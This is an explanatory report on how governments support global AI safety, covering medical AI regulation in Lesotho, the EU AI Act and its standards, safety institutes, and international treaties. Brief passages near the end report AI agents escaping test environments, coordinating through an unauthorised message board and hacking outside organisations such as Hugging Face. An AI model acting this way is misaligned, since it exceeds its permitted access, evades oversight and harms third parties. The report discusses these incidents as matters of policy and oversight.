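# What governments do for global AI safety: legal authority, money for capacity-building, and mutual recognition of standards

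## What governments contribute, and the terms used

Global AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm in any country, wherever the systems were made. Much of this work happens outside government. Companies build and test the systems, academics study how they fail, and standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write down how to check them. Governments add three things. They can give a safety rule or a testing body the force of law, which makes the state its legal anchor. They can spend public money on capacity-building, which is helping a country gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions it needs to use, test and govern AI. And they can accept another state's assessment as good enough for their own market. Each of these depends on the other two, as a small country's experience with medical AI shows.

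### A foreign X-ray reader in Lesotho

Lesotho, a country of just over two million people surrounded by South Africa, has one of the world's highest rates of tuberculosis (TB), and clinics there already use AI to look for it. Partners In Health's *6 Tech Innovations Improving Tuberculosis Care* (2026) describes software that reads a chest X-ray in under a minute and helps clinicians decide who needs further tests. The charity also sends out trucks with X-ray machines, whose crews screened 2,237 people between September 2025 and February 2026 and diagnosed 47 with TB. One program in use is qXR, from the Mumbai company Qure.ai. The company's own case study, *Transforming healthcare in Lesotho with AI*, describes a collaboration with the charity and the Ministry of Health.

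Someone has to judge whether such software is safe and works before it reaches patients, but Lesotho has no working authority to do this. Parliament passed an Act in 2023 to create a regulator for medicines and medical devices, but according to The Reporter's *Health ministry gets M5m for drug authority offices*, the new authority cannot operate until the government issues regulations under the Act. The National Assembly approved 5 million maloti for the authority's offices in 2026/27, less than 0.2 per cent of the health ministry's budget. In June 2026 the health minister led a delegation to Botswana to learn how it had set up its own regulator. The Botswana Medicines Regulatory Authority (BoMRA) told the visitors that it had become a full regulator less than a decade after the statute creating it, with technical support from the World Health Organization (WHO).

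In the meantime, countries can rely on foreign approvals. HLTH's *CE Mark For India-Made AI For Screening TB In Toddlers* (2025) reported that qXR had obtained a CE mark, which allows it to be sold in the European Union, for use on children up to the age of three. Such approvals can also make a product eligible for international health funding. The Global Fund finances programmes against HIV, TB and malaria and is separate from the proposed UN Global Fund for AI. Its *Medical Devices and Core Personal Protective Equipment* allows grant recipients to buy a device if regulators in the United States, the EU, Japan, Canada or Australia have stringently assessed it, or if it qualifies through one of several other routes, most of them run by WHO. The Global Fund's *List of eligible X-rays systems and CAD/AI software for TB Screening* (2025) has three programs that read X-rays for TB: the Dutch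 CAD4TB, the Indian qXR and the Chinese InferRead. All three qualify through the five named regulators, so an Indian or Chinese company can become eligible for an African health budget by winning approval in a third jurisdiction. The Global Fund's *Quality Assurance* still requires buyers to obey national law and obtain national authorisation where it applies, but this condition has very little effect in a country without a working regulator.

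The software gives each X-ray a score, and even with a foreign approval, the health service must still choose the score above which a patient goes for a laboratory test. The right cut-off depends on who the patients are, how common TB is and how many tests the laboratory can run. *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis*, a 2026 review, cites a pooled analysis of five South African studies in which CAD4TB, set to catch 90 per cent of TB cases, correctly cleared only 44.9 per cent of people without the disease. If 10 in every 1,000 people screened had TB, the software at that setting would find nine of them and also flag about 545 people without TB for tests.

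Choosing a better setting takes local data. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening* (2025) ran two versions of the program on 6,524 chest images from Lesotho and South Africa. But *The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays* (2023) warned that some sites lack the resources and data to set their own thresholds. Collecting that data takes money, and ordering a clinic to stop using software that performs badly takes legal authority. A European certificate gives Lesotho neither the local data nor the authority. Recognizing foreign standards still helps, because even a fully staffed regulator in Maseru would struggle to re-examine every imported device from scratch. It would get further by accepting foreign findings and spending its own effort on local questions.

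### From written requirement to market

Most of the terms in this subject come from the series of documents and checks that leads to the CE mark on an X-ray reader.

The law first requires, in general terms, that the device be safe and perform as its maker claims. Technical standards give people specific ways to check this. A standard is a published specification of what a product or process must do, or of how to test it, and it is voluntary unless a law refers to it. For example, ISO 13485 covers quality management at medical device companies. The manufacturer designs the software using the relevant standards, tests it on X-rays from patients whose diagnosis is already known, and records the results in a technical file.

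Conformity assessment is the work of showing that something meets stated requirements. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's national accreditation body explain that the maker, a customer or an independent conformity assessment body can do it. Assessors use methods such as laboratory testing, inspecting documents and auditing organisations. For diagnostic software, EU law requires an independent body. A body that an EU member state has designated for this work is called a notified body. It audits the company's quality management and examines the technical file. Kuch and Kirmes describe the same two steps for the high-risk systems that need an outside assessment under the EU's AI Act.

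If the software passes, the body issues a certificate. This written attestation by an independent third party is called certification, and it allows the manufacturer to put the CE mark on the product and sell it in all 27 member states.

Accreditation is an official finding that a conformity assessment body, such as a laboratory or certifier, is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of check. It applies to the body, not to the X-ray software, although companies' marketing sometimes confuses the two. Accreditation matters for trade because it gives a regulator in another country a reason to trust results from a laboratory that its own staff have never visited.

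Kuch and Kirmes argue that these procedures are general enough to cover AI, and that the gap is in measurement. Nobody has agreed how much bias in a dataset is acceptable, what score makes a model "robust", or which test should produce that score. An accredited laboratory can therefore follow its procedure correctly and still have no agreed figure to compare its result with. This weakens the case for accepting foreign AI certificates, since a trading partner needs to know what a pass means as well as who awarded it.

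### Harmonisation, equivalence, mutual recognition and reliance

The chain described so far operates within one legal system. When the product crosses a border, officials and commentators use four terms for what may happen next, often interchangeably. Driving licences can illustrate the differences between them.

Harmonisation means that several states adopt the same rules or standards, as when two neighbouring countries introduce an identical driving test. *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), a guide from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), gives the EU's CE marking system as its example. It distinguishes harmonisation from convergence, in which rules grow more alike over time without becoming uniform. Identical rules do not by themselves oblige anyone to accept a foreign result, so both countries could still make every newcomer retake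 the driving test.

Equivalence is a finding that another state's rules, though different, protect people as well as one's own. A country might study its neighbour's driving test, which has a longer theory paper and a shorter drive, and conclude that the people who pass are just as safe. Such findings are often partial. The IMDRF guide describes a regulator that sorts devices into four risk classes and wants to use the decisions of a regulator with three. Its staff map one scheme onto the other and find that the other regulator exempts low-risk devices from registration. They decide to accept foreign decisions only for moderate-risk and high-risk devices, which the other regulator has assessed.

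Under mutual recognition, states accept each other's test results, certificates or approvals, usually through a formal mutual recognition agreement (MRA). For example, two neighbouring countries might agree to let each other's licence holders drive. Australia and the United Kingdom have an MRA for medical devices. The UK accepts without further review some certificates that the Australian regulator issues to Australian manufacturers, and Australia accepts some certificates from UK assessment bodies.

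Reliance asks nothing of the other side. A country that lets tourists drive on any foreign licence, whatever happens to its own citizens abroad, is relying on foreign examiners. Singapore's device regulator shortens its review when a regulator on its approved list has already cleared a product, and Brazil's does much the same. Both keep the final decision and can ask for more information. (The IMDRF uses "reliance" as an umbrella term that includes recognition. Keeping the words separate makes it easier to see whether the foreign state owes anything in return.)

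Reliance is the cheapest option for a small state, and international bodies have tried to make it easier. In July 2026 WHO (2026) published a list of 12 device regulators that others can look to, including those of China, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and the EU. WHO drew up the list from the regulators that its prequalification programme already recognised and from membership of the IMDRF's management committee; full evaluations of their performance are still to come. Users are responsible for how they use the list, which is difficult for Lesotho because reliance in the strict sense requires a domestic regulator to weigh the foreign decision and answer for the outcome. Until Lesotho's authority opens, ministries, charities and funders consider foreign approvals when buying equipment, which gets it into clinics but leaves no regulator accountable for it.

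### Certificates, approvals and evaluations

It also matters which kind of assessment a state accepts. Three kinds are common in discussions of AI safety, and they support quite different conclusions.

A management certificate concerns how an organisation works. The main standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, and an auditor who certifies a company against it has examined how the company manages its AI systems, but has not found that any particular system is safe. Spotlight's *Medical Devices Aren't Regulated in SA, but That Is Set to Change* reported in October 2025 that South Africa had accredited six local bodies to certify companies against ISO 13485, a management standard for medical devices, and that companies renewing their licences had to show a certificate or prove that they were seeking one. Yet the devices themselves remained mostly unregulated, and companies could sell them without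 any independent regulator confirming that they worked. Kuch and Kirmes nevertheless think management certificates are especially important for AI. They argue that when a model is too complex for anyone to predict its behaviour reliably, an assessor can at least examine how the company controls the conditions of its use. That is a fair argument for having the certificates, but not for treating them as a substitute for product approval, since a state that recognises a foreign management certificate has accepted only that the company is competently run.

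A product approval permits the sale of a particular product for a particular purpose. Recognizing a foreign approval means letting that product into the market, so regulators insist that it be the same product. Singapore requires that the intended use not differ in any essential way from the one the foreign regulator approved, and Brazil requires the device to be essentially identical. This is harder to establish for software than for a syringe. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (2024) compared 12 TB-reading programs on 774 people in South Africa and found that suitable thresholds varied notably between products and between versions of the same product, so approval of one version may be a weak guide to the next.

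Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are the hardest to approve because they have no single intended use to be judged against. Instead, governments have evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how safely it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network.

AI safety institutes do much of this testing in government. They are public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, though their official names vary. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), is a directorate of the science and technology ministry. It dates from November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, trace the wider group of institutes to that meeting. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments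 launched a network to link the institutes. It now has ten members, including Kenya, and has been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). An institute is not necessarily a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, but point out that it has no legal power to make companies hand over their models and depends on their goodwill.

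Recognition means less for an evaluation than for an X-ray reader, because the British institute's tests do not end in a licence that another country could honour. A second government can only accept the findings as sound and decide not to repeat the work. *Safer together*, an essay by the think tank The Future Society, argued that this could give a model tested by one institute credibility across the whole network and save developers time and money. It also warned that institutes that relied too heavily on one another would be vulnerable if political relations worsened.

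Something close to that happened in 2026. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed an October newspaper report that the US government had asked American developers not to give Britain's institute new models before release, and had then dropped the request. Britain would have had no pre-release findings on the new models of any developer that complied, so other governments would have had no British findings on those models to recognise.

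## How national law gives safety standards and testing bodies their authority

Legislatures usually set a general requirement in law and leave the detail to a standards body, because technical standards are long and change often. The government then cites the finished standard, and its inspectors treat anyone who follows it as having met the requirement. The EU has regulated product safety this way since 1985, and its AI Act of 2024 extends the method to AI.

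### How a standard gains legal force

Article 17, on quality management, is the only part of the AI Act with a standard that has gone through this whole process. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data handling and accident reporting. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, such as screening job applicants. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety-related part of one, that needs outside assessment under older EU safety law, as X-ray readers do.

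Article 17 lists the subjects that the procedures must cover but does not give auditors criteria for judging whether a procedure is good. The European Commission, the EU's executive, therefore asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the details. They produced EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July as the first standard written to support the Act. It sets quality management requirements for providers of AI systems in any sector.

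Publishing a standard does not by itself give it legal effect. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard against the Act and, if the text reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission published the reference for EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must now assume that a company following EN 18286 meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. A company may use another method, but it must itself show that the method satisfies the law. Most companies prefer the safer route, so a cited standard is nearly compulsory in practice. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction*, a case about building materials, that a cited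 standard forms part of EU law.

The presumption covers only what the standard covers. Like the management certificates described earlier, EN 18286 concerns how a company is run. A maker of X-ray software can use the standard to show that it has a sound procedure for testing accuracy, but no cited standard yet sets how accurate the software must be.

Providers then assess their own compliance for most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need a notified body. AI inside a regulated product goes through the assessment already required under product law. Once a system is on sale, market surveillance authorities can investigate it, order corrections and impose fines.

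### What the EU AI Act requires in December 2026

The standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, EN 18286 was the only cited standard. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published standards and 35 in development from their joint committee, but the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, neither of which gives a company any presumption of conformity.

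In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to develop standards faster. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explained that a draft with a positive result at the consultation stage could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. This saves months, but a flaw pointed out during consultation could remain in a standard with legal force until the committee revises it.

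Legislators also postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its preamble, the main reasons were that the standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements the Act needs. The timetable is now as follows.

| Duty | Applies from | Original date |
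|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Most other rules, including the marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New in 2026 |
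| High-risk duties for uses on the Act's list | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

The EU's AI-specific safety requirements will not apply to the software used in Lesotho until August 2028 at the earliest, more than a year and a half from now. For now, the software's CE mark is based on medical device law alone. The requirements may not apply even in August 2028, because a type of system already on the EU market by then is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. AI developers update their products often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where existing product law protects people equally well, so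 that companies can drop the overlapping AI duties.

For frontier models, legal duties already apply but no standard exists. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, and providers of the most capable ones must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. As of October 2026, European Parliament Research noted, the Commission had not asked for standards on these models. Instead, the Commission points providers to a voluntary code of practice. They can use the code to show how they comply, but following it creates no presumption of conformity. A developer that signs it therefore has less legal certainty than a company that follows a cited standard, and the authority must do more work to decide whether the developer's testing was good enough.

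### What testing bodies can demand

The AI Office, a part of the Commission, oversees general-purpose models and also represents the EU in the International Network. The Act lets the Commission demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

With the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council gave the office similar powers over some AI systems, as distinct from the models inside them. These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, and systems within very large online platforms. Officials can order access to such a system, make the company preserve data, question its staff and copy its records. They can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on a company that does not comply.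 National authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products, including X-ray readers.

These powers have geographical and legal limits. Officials may enter business premises only inside the EU, but most frontier developers are based in the United States or China. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The case raised the question whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. If coverage depends on whether the model was already on the market, the law could be weakest before release, when a developer knows least about what its model can do.

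Elsewhere, governments have mostly set up testing bodies without giving them powers of this kind.

| Testing body | Legal basis | Can it compel access to a model? | Can it share findings abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | AI Act | Yes, with fines for refusal | Yes, with foreign regulators under confidentiality arrangements |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | AI Basic Act | No, but the science ministry can demand documents and investigate | International cooperation is one of its statutory tasks |
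| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Government decision, 2024 | No, and the AI Promotion Act of 2025 did not change this | No specific statutory procedure |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department decision, reorganised in 2025 | Not under its 2025 mandate | Within its agreements with developers and federal law on trade secrets |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government decision, 2023 | No | Depends on its agreements with developers |
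| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Government decision, 2024 | Not under its 2024 mandate | No specific statutory procedure |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to the EU's approach. It places safety duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. But it separates research from enforcement. The institute studies risks and ways of testing for them, while the ministry investigates and issues orders. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. That sum would be small for a large foreign developer, so the ministry's power to order a company to stop or correct a violation matters more.

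Japan's AI Promotion Act relies on persuasion and has no penalties. It calls for businesses to cooperate with government policy, and it allows the government to investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and to offer guidance. Canada proposed a stronger law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill died when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025, leaving the new institute to work without it.

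In the United States, the federal centre tests models under voluntary agreements, and the strongest legal duties at first came from California. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to 1 million dollars per violation. The law created no testing body and no right to examine a model. California can therefore punish a developer for hiding an incident, but it must rely largely on the developer's own account of how the model behaves.

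An authority that can legally obtain information may not be allowed to share it. Article 78 of the EU Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" that have agreed to protect it. The British institute is not a regulator, so it may not qualify. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office may use information from its investigations of AI systems only for the purposes of the Act, which could prevent it from helping a foreign institute with a separate inquiry. The office must publish its final decisions on those systems, including the company's name and any penalty, but a foreign safety tester would probably learn more from the underlying test results.

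A commentary on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued more broadly that Article 78 protects trade secrets so heavily that it weakens oversight. In its view, the Act fails to distinguish publishing a secret, which can help competitors, from showing it to a regulator who must keep it confidential. The distinction is sound, but the complaint applies less to the AI Office, which can now order companies to open their systems, than to foreign governments and outside researchers, who cannot.

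### State authority and private certification

Many of these bodies depend on goodwill, which raises the question of whether states need to be involved. Private laboratories already certify many products, and companies could hire them to test AI.

One argument for having the state set safety rules is consent. A safety rule determines how much risk people must accept and who pays to reduce it. Voters can remove legislators who make these choices badly, but they can't remove a certifier. The argument is weaker when rules affect people in other countries, since patients in Lesotho have no vote in the European elections that shape the rules for their X-ray software.

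National law also provides enforcement, because only a state can compel a company to give testers access to its model or to withdraw a product from sale. A private tester needs developers to cooperate, as the British institute does, and a developer who dislikes its findings can hire another tester.

Laws also tend to outlast governments. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. Changing a statute takes longer and happens in public. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules needed votes in both the Parliament and the Council, and the rest of the Act stayed in force. Even so, a statute isn't guaranteed to last, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

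Critics reply that states are too slow for a technology that changes every few months. The EU's timetable supports them, as the Commission first requested standards in May 2023 and had one to cite by October 2026. But the organisations that missed the 2025 deadlines were private, and they were seeking agreement among companies, researchers and consumer groups. A certifier that didn't seek this agreement could publish a test within weeks, but others would have less reason to accept it. A legislature can also reduce the problem by setting the goal in law and leaving the test methods to documents that are easier to revise.

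They also doubt that governments can hire people who understand frontier models. The vulnerabilities the British institute has found are good evidence that they can, at least when a government makes hiring a priority. If the AI Office is short of staff, it may appoint independent experts and auditors, and it can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules. The amended Act also entitles the office to adequate resources but doesn't specify an amount, so its capacity still depends on each EU budget.

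Capture, in which regulated companies gain control over the people who write or enforce the rules, is harder to answer. In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, about the committee writing the AI standards. According to the Ombudsman, the organisation objected that the committee's membership and minutes were not public and that big technology companies dominated it. There are some safeguards. The Council of the EU notes that AI Office staff take part in the working groups and assess drafts as they develop. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits the consumer organisation ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning.

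In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews standards meaningfully before approving them, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. Under a purely private scheme, the complainant would have had no ombudsman to turn to. Still, the decision came six weeks after the Commission had given the first standard legal force, too late to affect how the committee wrote it.

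The strongest arguments for private certification are its speed and reach. Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers backed in the 1890s because electrical fires were costing them money, tested equipment long before most governments regulated it. A private certificate also needs no treaty to be accepted abroad, because buyers in any country can choose to trust it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a middle course in which the government sets the safety outcomes and licenses competing private regulators. Each developer would have to choose a regulator, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes.

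Competition could encourage better tests, but it could also encourage easier ones, because the developer pays for them. The EU has seen how private checks can fail. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone while holding a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. The company hid the silicone before the auditors' visits, and French government inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010. The certificate had state backing, so the case also counts against governments that delegate checks and then fail to supervise them. But the sales stopped only when an authority with the power to arrive unannounced and seize evidence intervened.

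The most sensible arrangement is probably for private bodies to do much of the testing while a public authority licenses them, checks their work and takes responsibility for the result. The EU's 2026 amendments take this approach for high-risk systems that fall under the AI Office and need an outside assessment. The office is responsible for the assessment, a notified body carries it out on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly. But the provider still pays the notified body directly, so the financial tie that makes private certification suspect remains.

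## How treaties, declarations and new organisations commit states

National AI law has less force abroad, so governments have also made promises to one another. Of the seven main agreements and appeals on AI since September 2024, only one contains legal duties about how people build and use AI, and it is not yet in force.

### Four kinds of commitment

A political declaration commits states the least. Leaders announce what they intend to do, usually without asking their parliaments, and a government that later changes its mind breaks no law, though it risks its reputation and its partners' goodwill. Declarations have the advantage that they can be agreed quickly, and companies can sign them too.

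A UN General Assembly resolution has more formal weight because all 193 member states can vote on it. It is normally still a recommendation to states, but it has legal effect inside the UN, where the Assembly can use it to create a new body and give it a task. The Security Council can go further and bind every member state, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto its decisions.

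Treaties bind the states that join them, but a treaty that founds an organisation may oblige members only to pay their share and follow its procedures. A treaty with substantive duties affects members' own law, because they may have to pass statutes, supervise companies or give injured people a way to complain.

| Instrument | Kind | Backers | Legal duties on states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Treaty with substantive duties | 21 signatories, one ratification by October 2026 | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, once in force |
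| Agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | Treaty founding an organisation | 38 founding members; China ratified first | Pay contributions and follow procedures, once in force |
| Resolution 79/325 (2025) | General Assembly resolution | UN General Assembly | None on AI safety; it sets the terms for two UN bodies |
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | Annex to a General Assembly resolution | UN General Assembly | None |
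| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | Political declaration | Leaders and ministers from 21 countries, and the European Commission | None |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Political declaration | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders | None |
| Bridgetown call (November 2026) | Political appeal | UN Secretary-General, at a summit with Barbados | None |

A precise promise that a company would be embarrassed to break can have more effect than a vague treaty article, even if the promise has no legal force.

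### From signature to entry into force

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention for signature in September 2024 and describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep AI use fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries that join must give people a remedy when an AI system violates their rights, and have ways to assess and reduce risks.

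A government that signs a treaty shows that it intends to join and must not undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it does not yet have to carry out the treaty's duties. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories. They include the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Ukraine, but not China or any individual EU member state.

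Ratification is a signatory's formal agreement to be bound by a treaty, normally given after its legislature has approved. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reported that the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Council of Europe announced that the EU then ratified on 15 May 2026, and by October nobody else had followed. The United States signed under President Biden, but ratification would need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. President Trump's administration opposes global governance of AI and is unlikely to ask the Senate to approve the convention.

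The Convention starts to bind those who have ratified it when it enters into force. According to the Council of Europe, five signatories must ratify it first, including at least three of the Council's member states, and it then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council. Even if four countries, including at least three member states, had ratified on 5 December 2026, the Convention would not have taken effect until 1 April 2027. It would then have bound those four countries and the EU, but not the other 16 signatories.

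The Convention's rules apply directly to public authorities, but it also lets countries choose how to deal with private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. A country must address the risks from companies, either by applying the Convention's main chapters or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database records that Norway has chosen the main chapters and Ukraine the other measures. The EU will apply the chapters through its AI Act.

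The Convention adds few new duties for companies in Europe. It mainly makes existing ones harder to abandon, because if the EU repealed the AI Act, it would need another way to meet its treaty obligations. The Convention does much less to prevent delay. Two months after ratifying it, the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties, and the Convention sets no deadline for them. It also creates no court, so countries will report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss a poor record but cannot fine anyone.

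### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main initiative is a treaty that creates an institution without changing its members' AI laws. The Chinese government proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

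More countries soon joined them. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European standardisation project in China, lists 37 members: 16 in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The members include Lesotho and Kenya, although Kenya also belongs to the International Network of AI safety institutes.

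By November the official count was 38. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, making China the first country to do so. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, so it still needed two more.

The agreement restricts WAICO to civilian AI, according to an article-by-article analysis by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. The organisation is to help build capacity, encourage open-source development, cooperate with the UN, and match members that need AI with members that can supply it. It is also to align members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. This alignment is a form of harmonisation and could make mutual recognition easier.

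None of these functions requires a member to test a model, report an incident or keep a dangerous system off the market. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could eventually adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. Such principles seem to go far beyond aligning policies and sharing good practice, and governments that joined for training and technology may resist them.

A Council of all the members will make the decisions, and a Secretariat will carry them out. Two-thirds of members must be present for a meeting to be valid. The Council seeks consensus first, and if it cannot reach one, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough. With all 38 countries as members, 26 would have to attend and as few as 18 could decide. If the organisation starts with three members, two of them could hold a valid meeting. Countries that ratify early will therefore have a large say in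 the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the admission of new members. Lesotho has signed but will have no vote until it ratifies.

WAICO's members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. That scale has a special class for the least developed countries, so Lesotho should pay little. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which may not distort the organisation's purposes. This safeguard matters because AI companies could end up funding a body that coordinates AI standards. The strength of the safeguard will depend on rules the Council has yet to write.

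An organisation also needs legal personality, which lets it own property, sign contracts and make agreements in its own name. The Chinese Foreign Ministry describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, and without legal personality it could hardly run a budget or sell services. Courts can sometimes infer legal personality without an explicit clause. In 1949 the International Court of Justice inferred the UN's international legal personality from the work its members had given it, and the same reasoning would probably cover WAICO.

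### What the General Assembly created

The Global Digital Compact is a set of commitments on digital technology that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as an annex to resolution 79/1. In it, states agreed to create two bodies for AI, and resolution 79/325 of August 2025 set out how they would work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and its experts may inform governments but not instruct them. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss policy. It held its first session in July 2026 and will hold its second in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

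Magliveras argued in August 2026 that UN initiatives of this kind cannot produce binding rules and that nobody was discussing a UN treaty on AI. A month later Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, urged the General Assembly to move faster towards such a treaty, but a speech alone does not amount to negotiations.

The panel has still been useful. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the panel's September brief on a serious incident two months earlier. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The brief gave governments with no AI specialists an account by experts whom neither the company nor a rival power had appointed. But the panel has no right to enter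 a laboratory, so it depends on what companies and governments disclose.

### Three appeals in the autumn of 2026

The July incident and others like it led to a burst of diplomacy. Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that leaders and ministers from 21 countries had signed, along with the European Commission. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. Norway's government counted 22 supporters, which matches 21 countries plus the Commission.

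The signatories want companies to test every frontier model before release and to give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to agree on common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region can get trusted evaluations. They also ask UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

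This is the most ambitious of the three appeals, but its main demand, mandatory testing, would need legislation. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, did not sign, nor did Britain, France, Japan or India.

Two days after the launch, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI belonged on the Council's agenda because it spreads expertise that people could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. The meeting was a briefing for ministers. The United States and China took opposite positions, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

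France then gathered signatures for its own text, the Paris Declaration of 9 November. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Three of these had been missing in September. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

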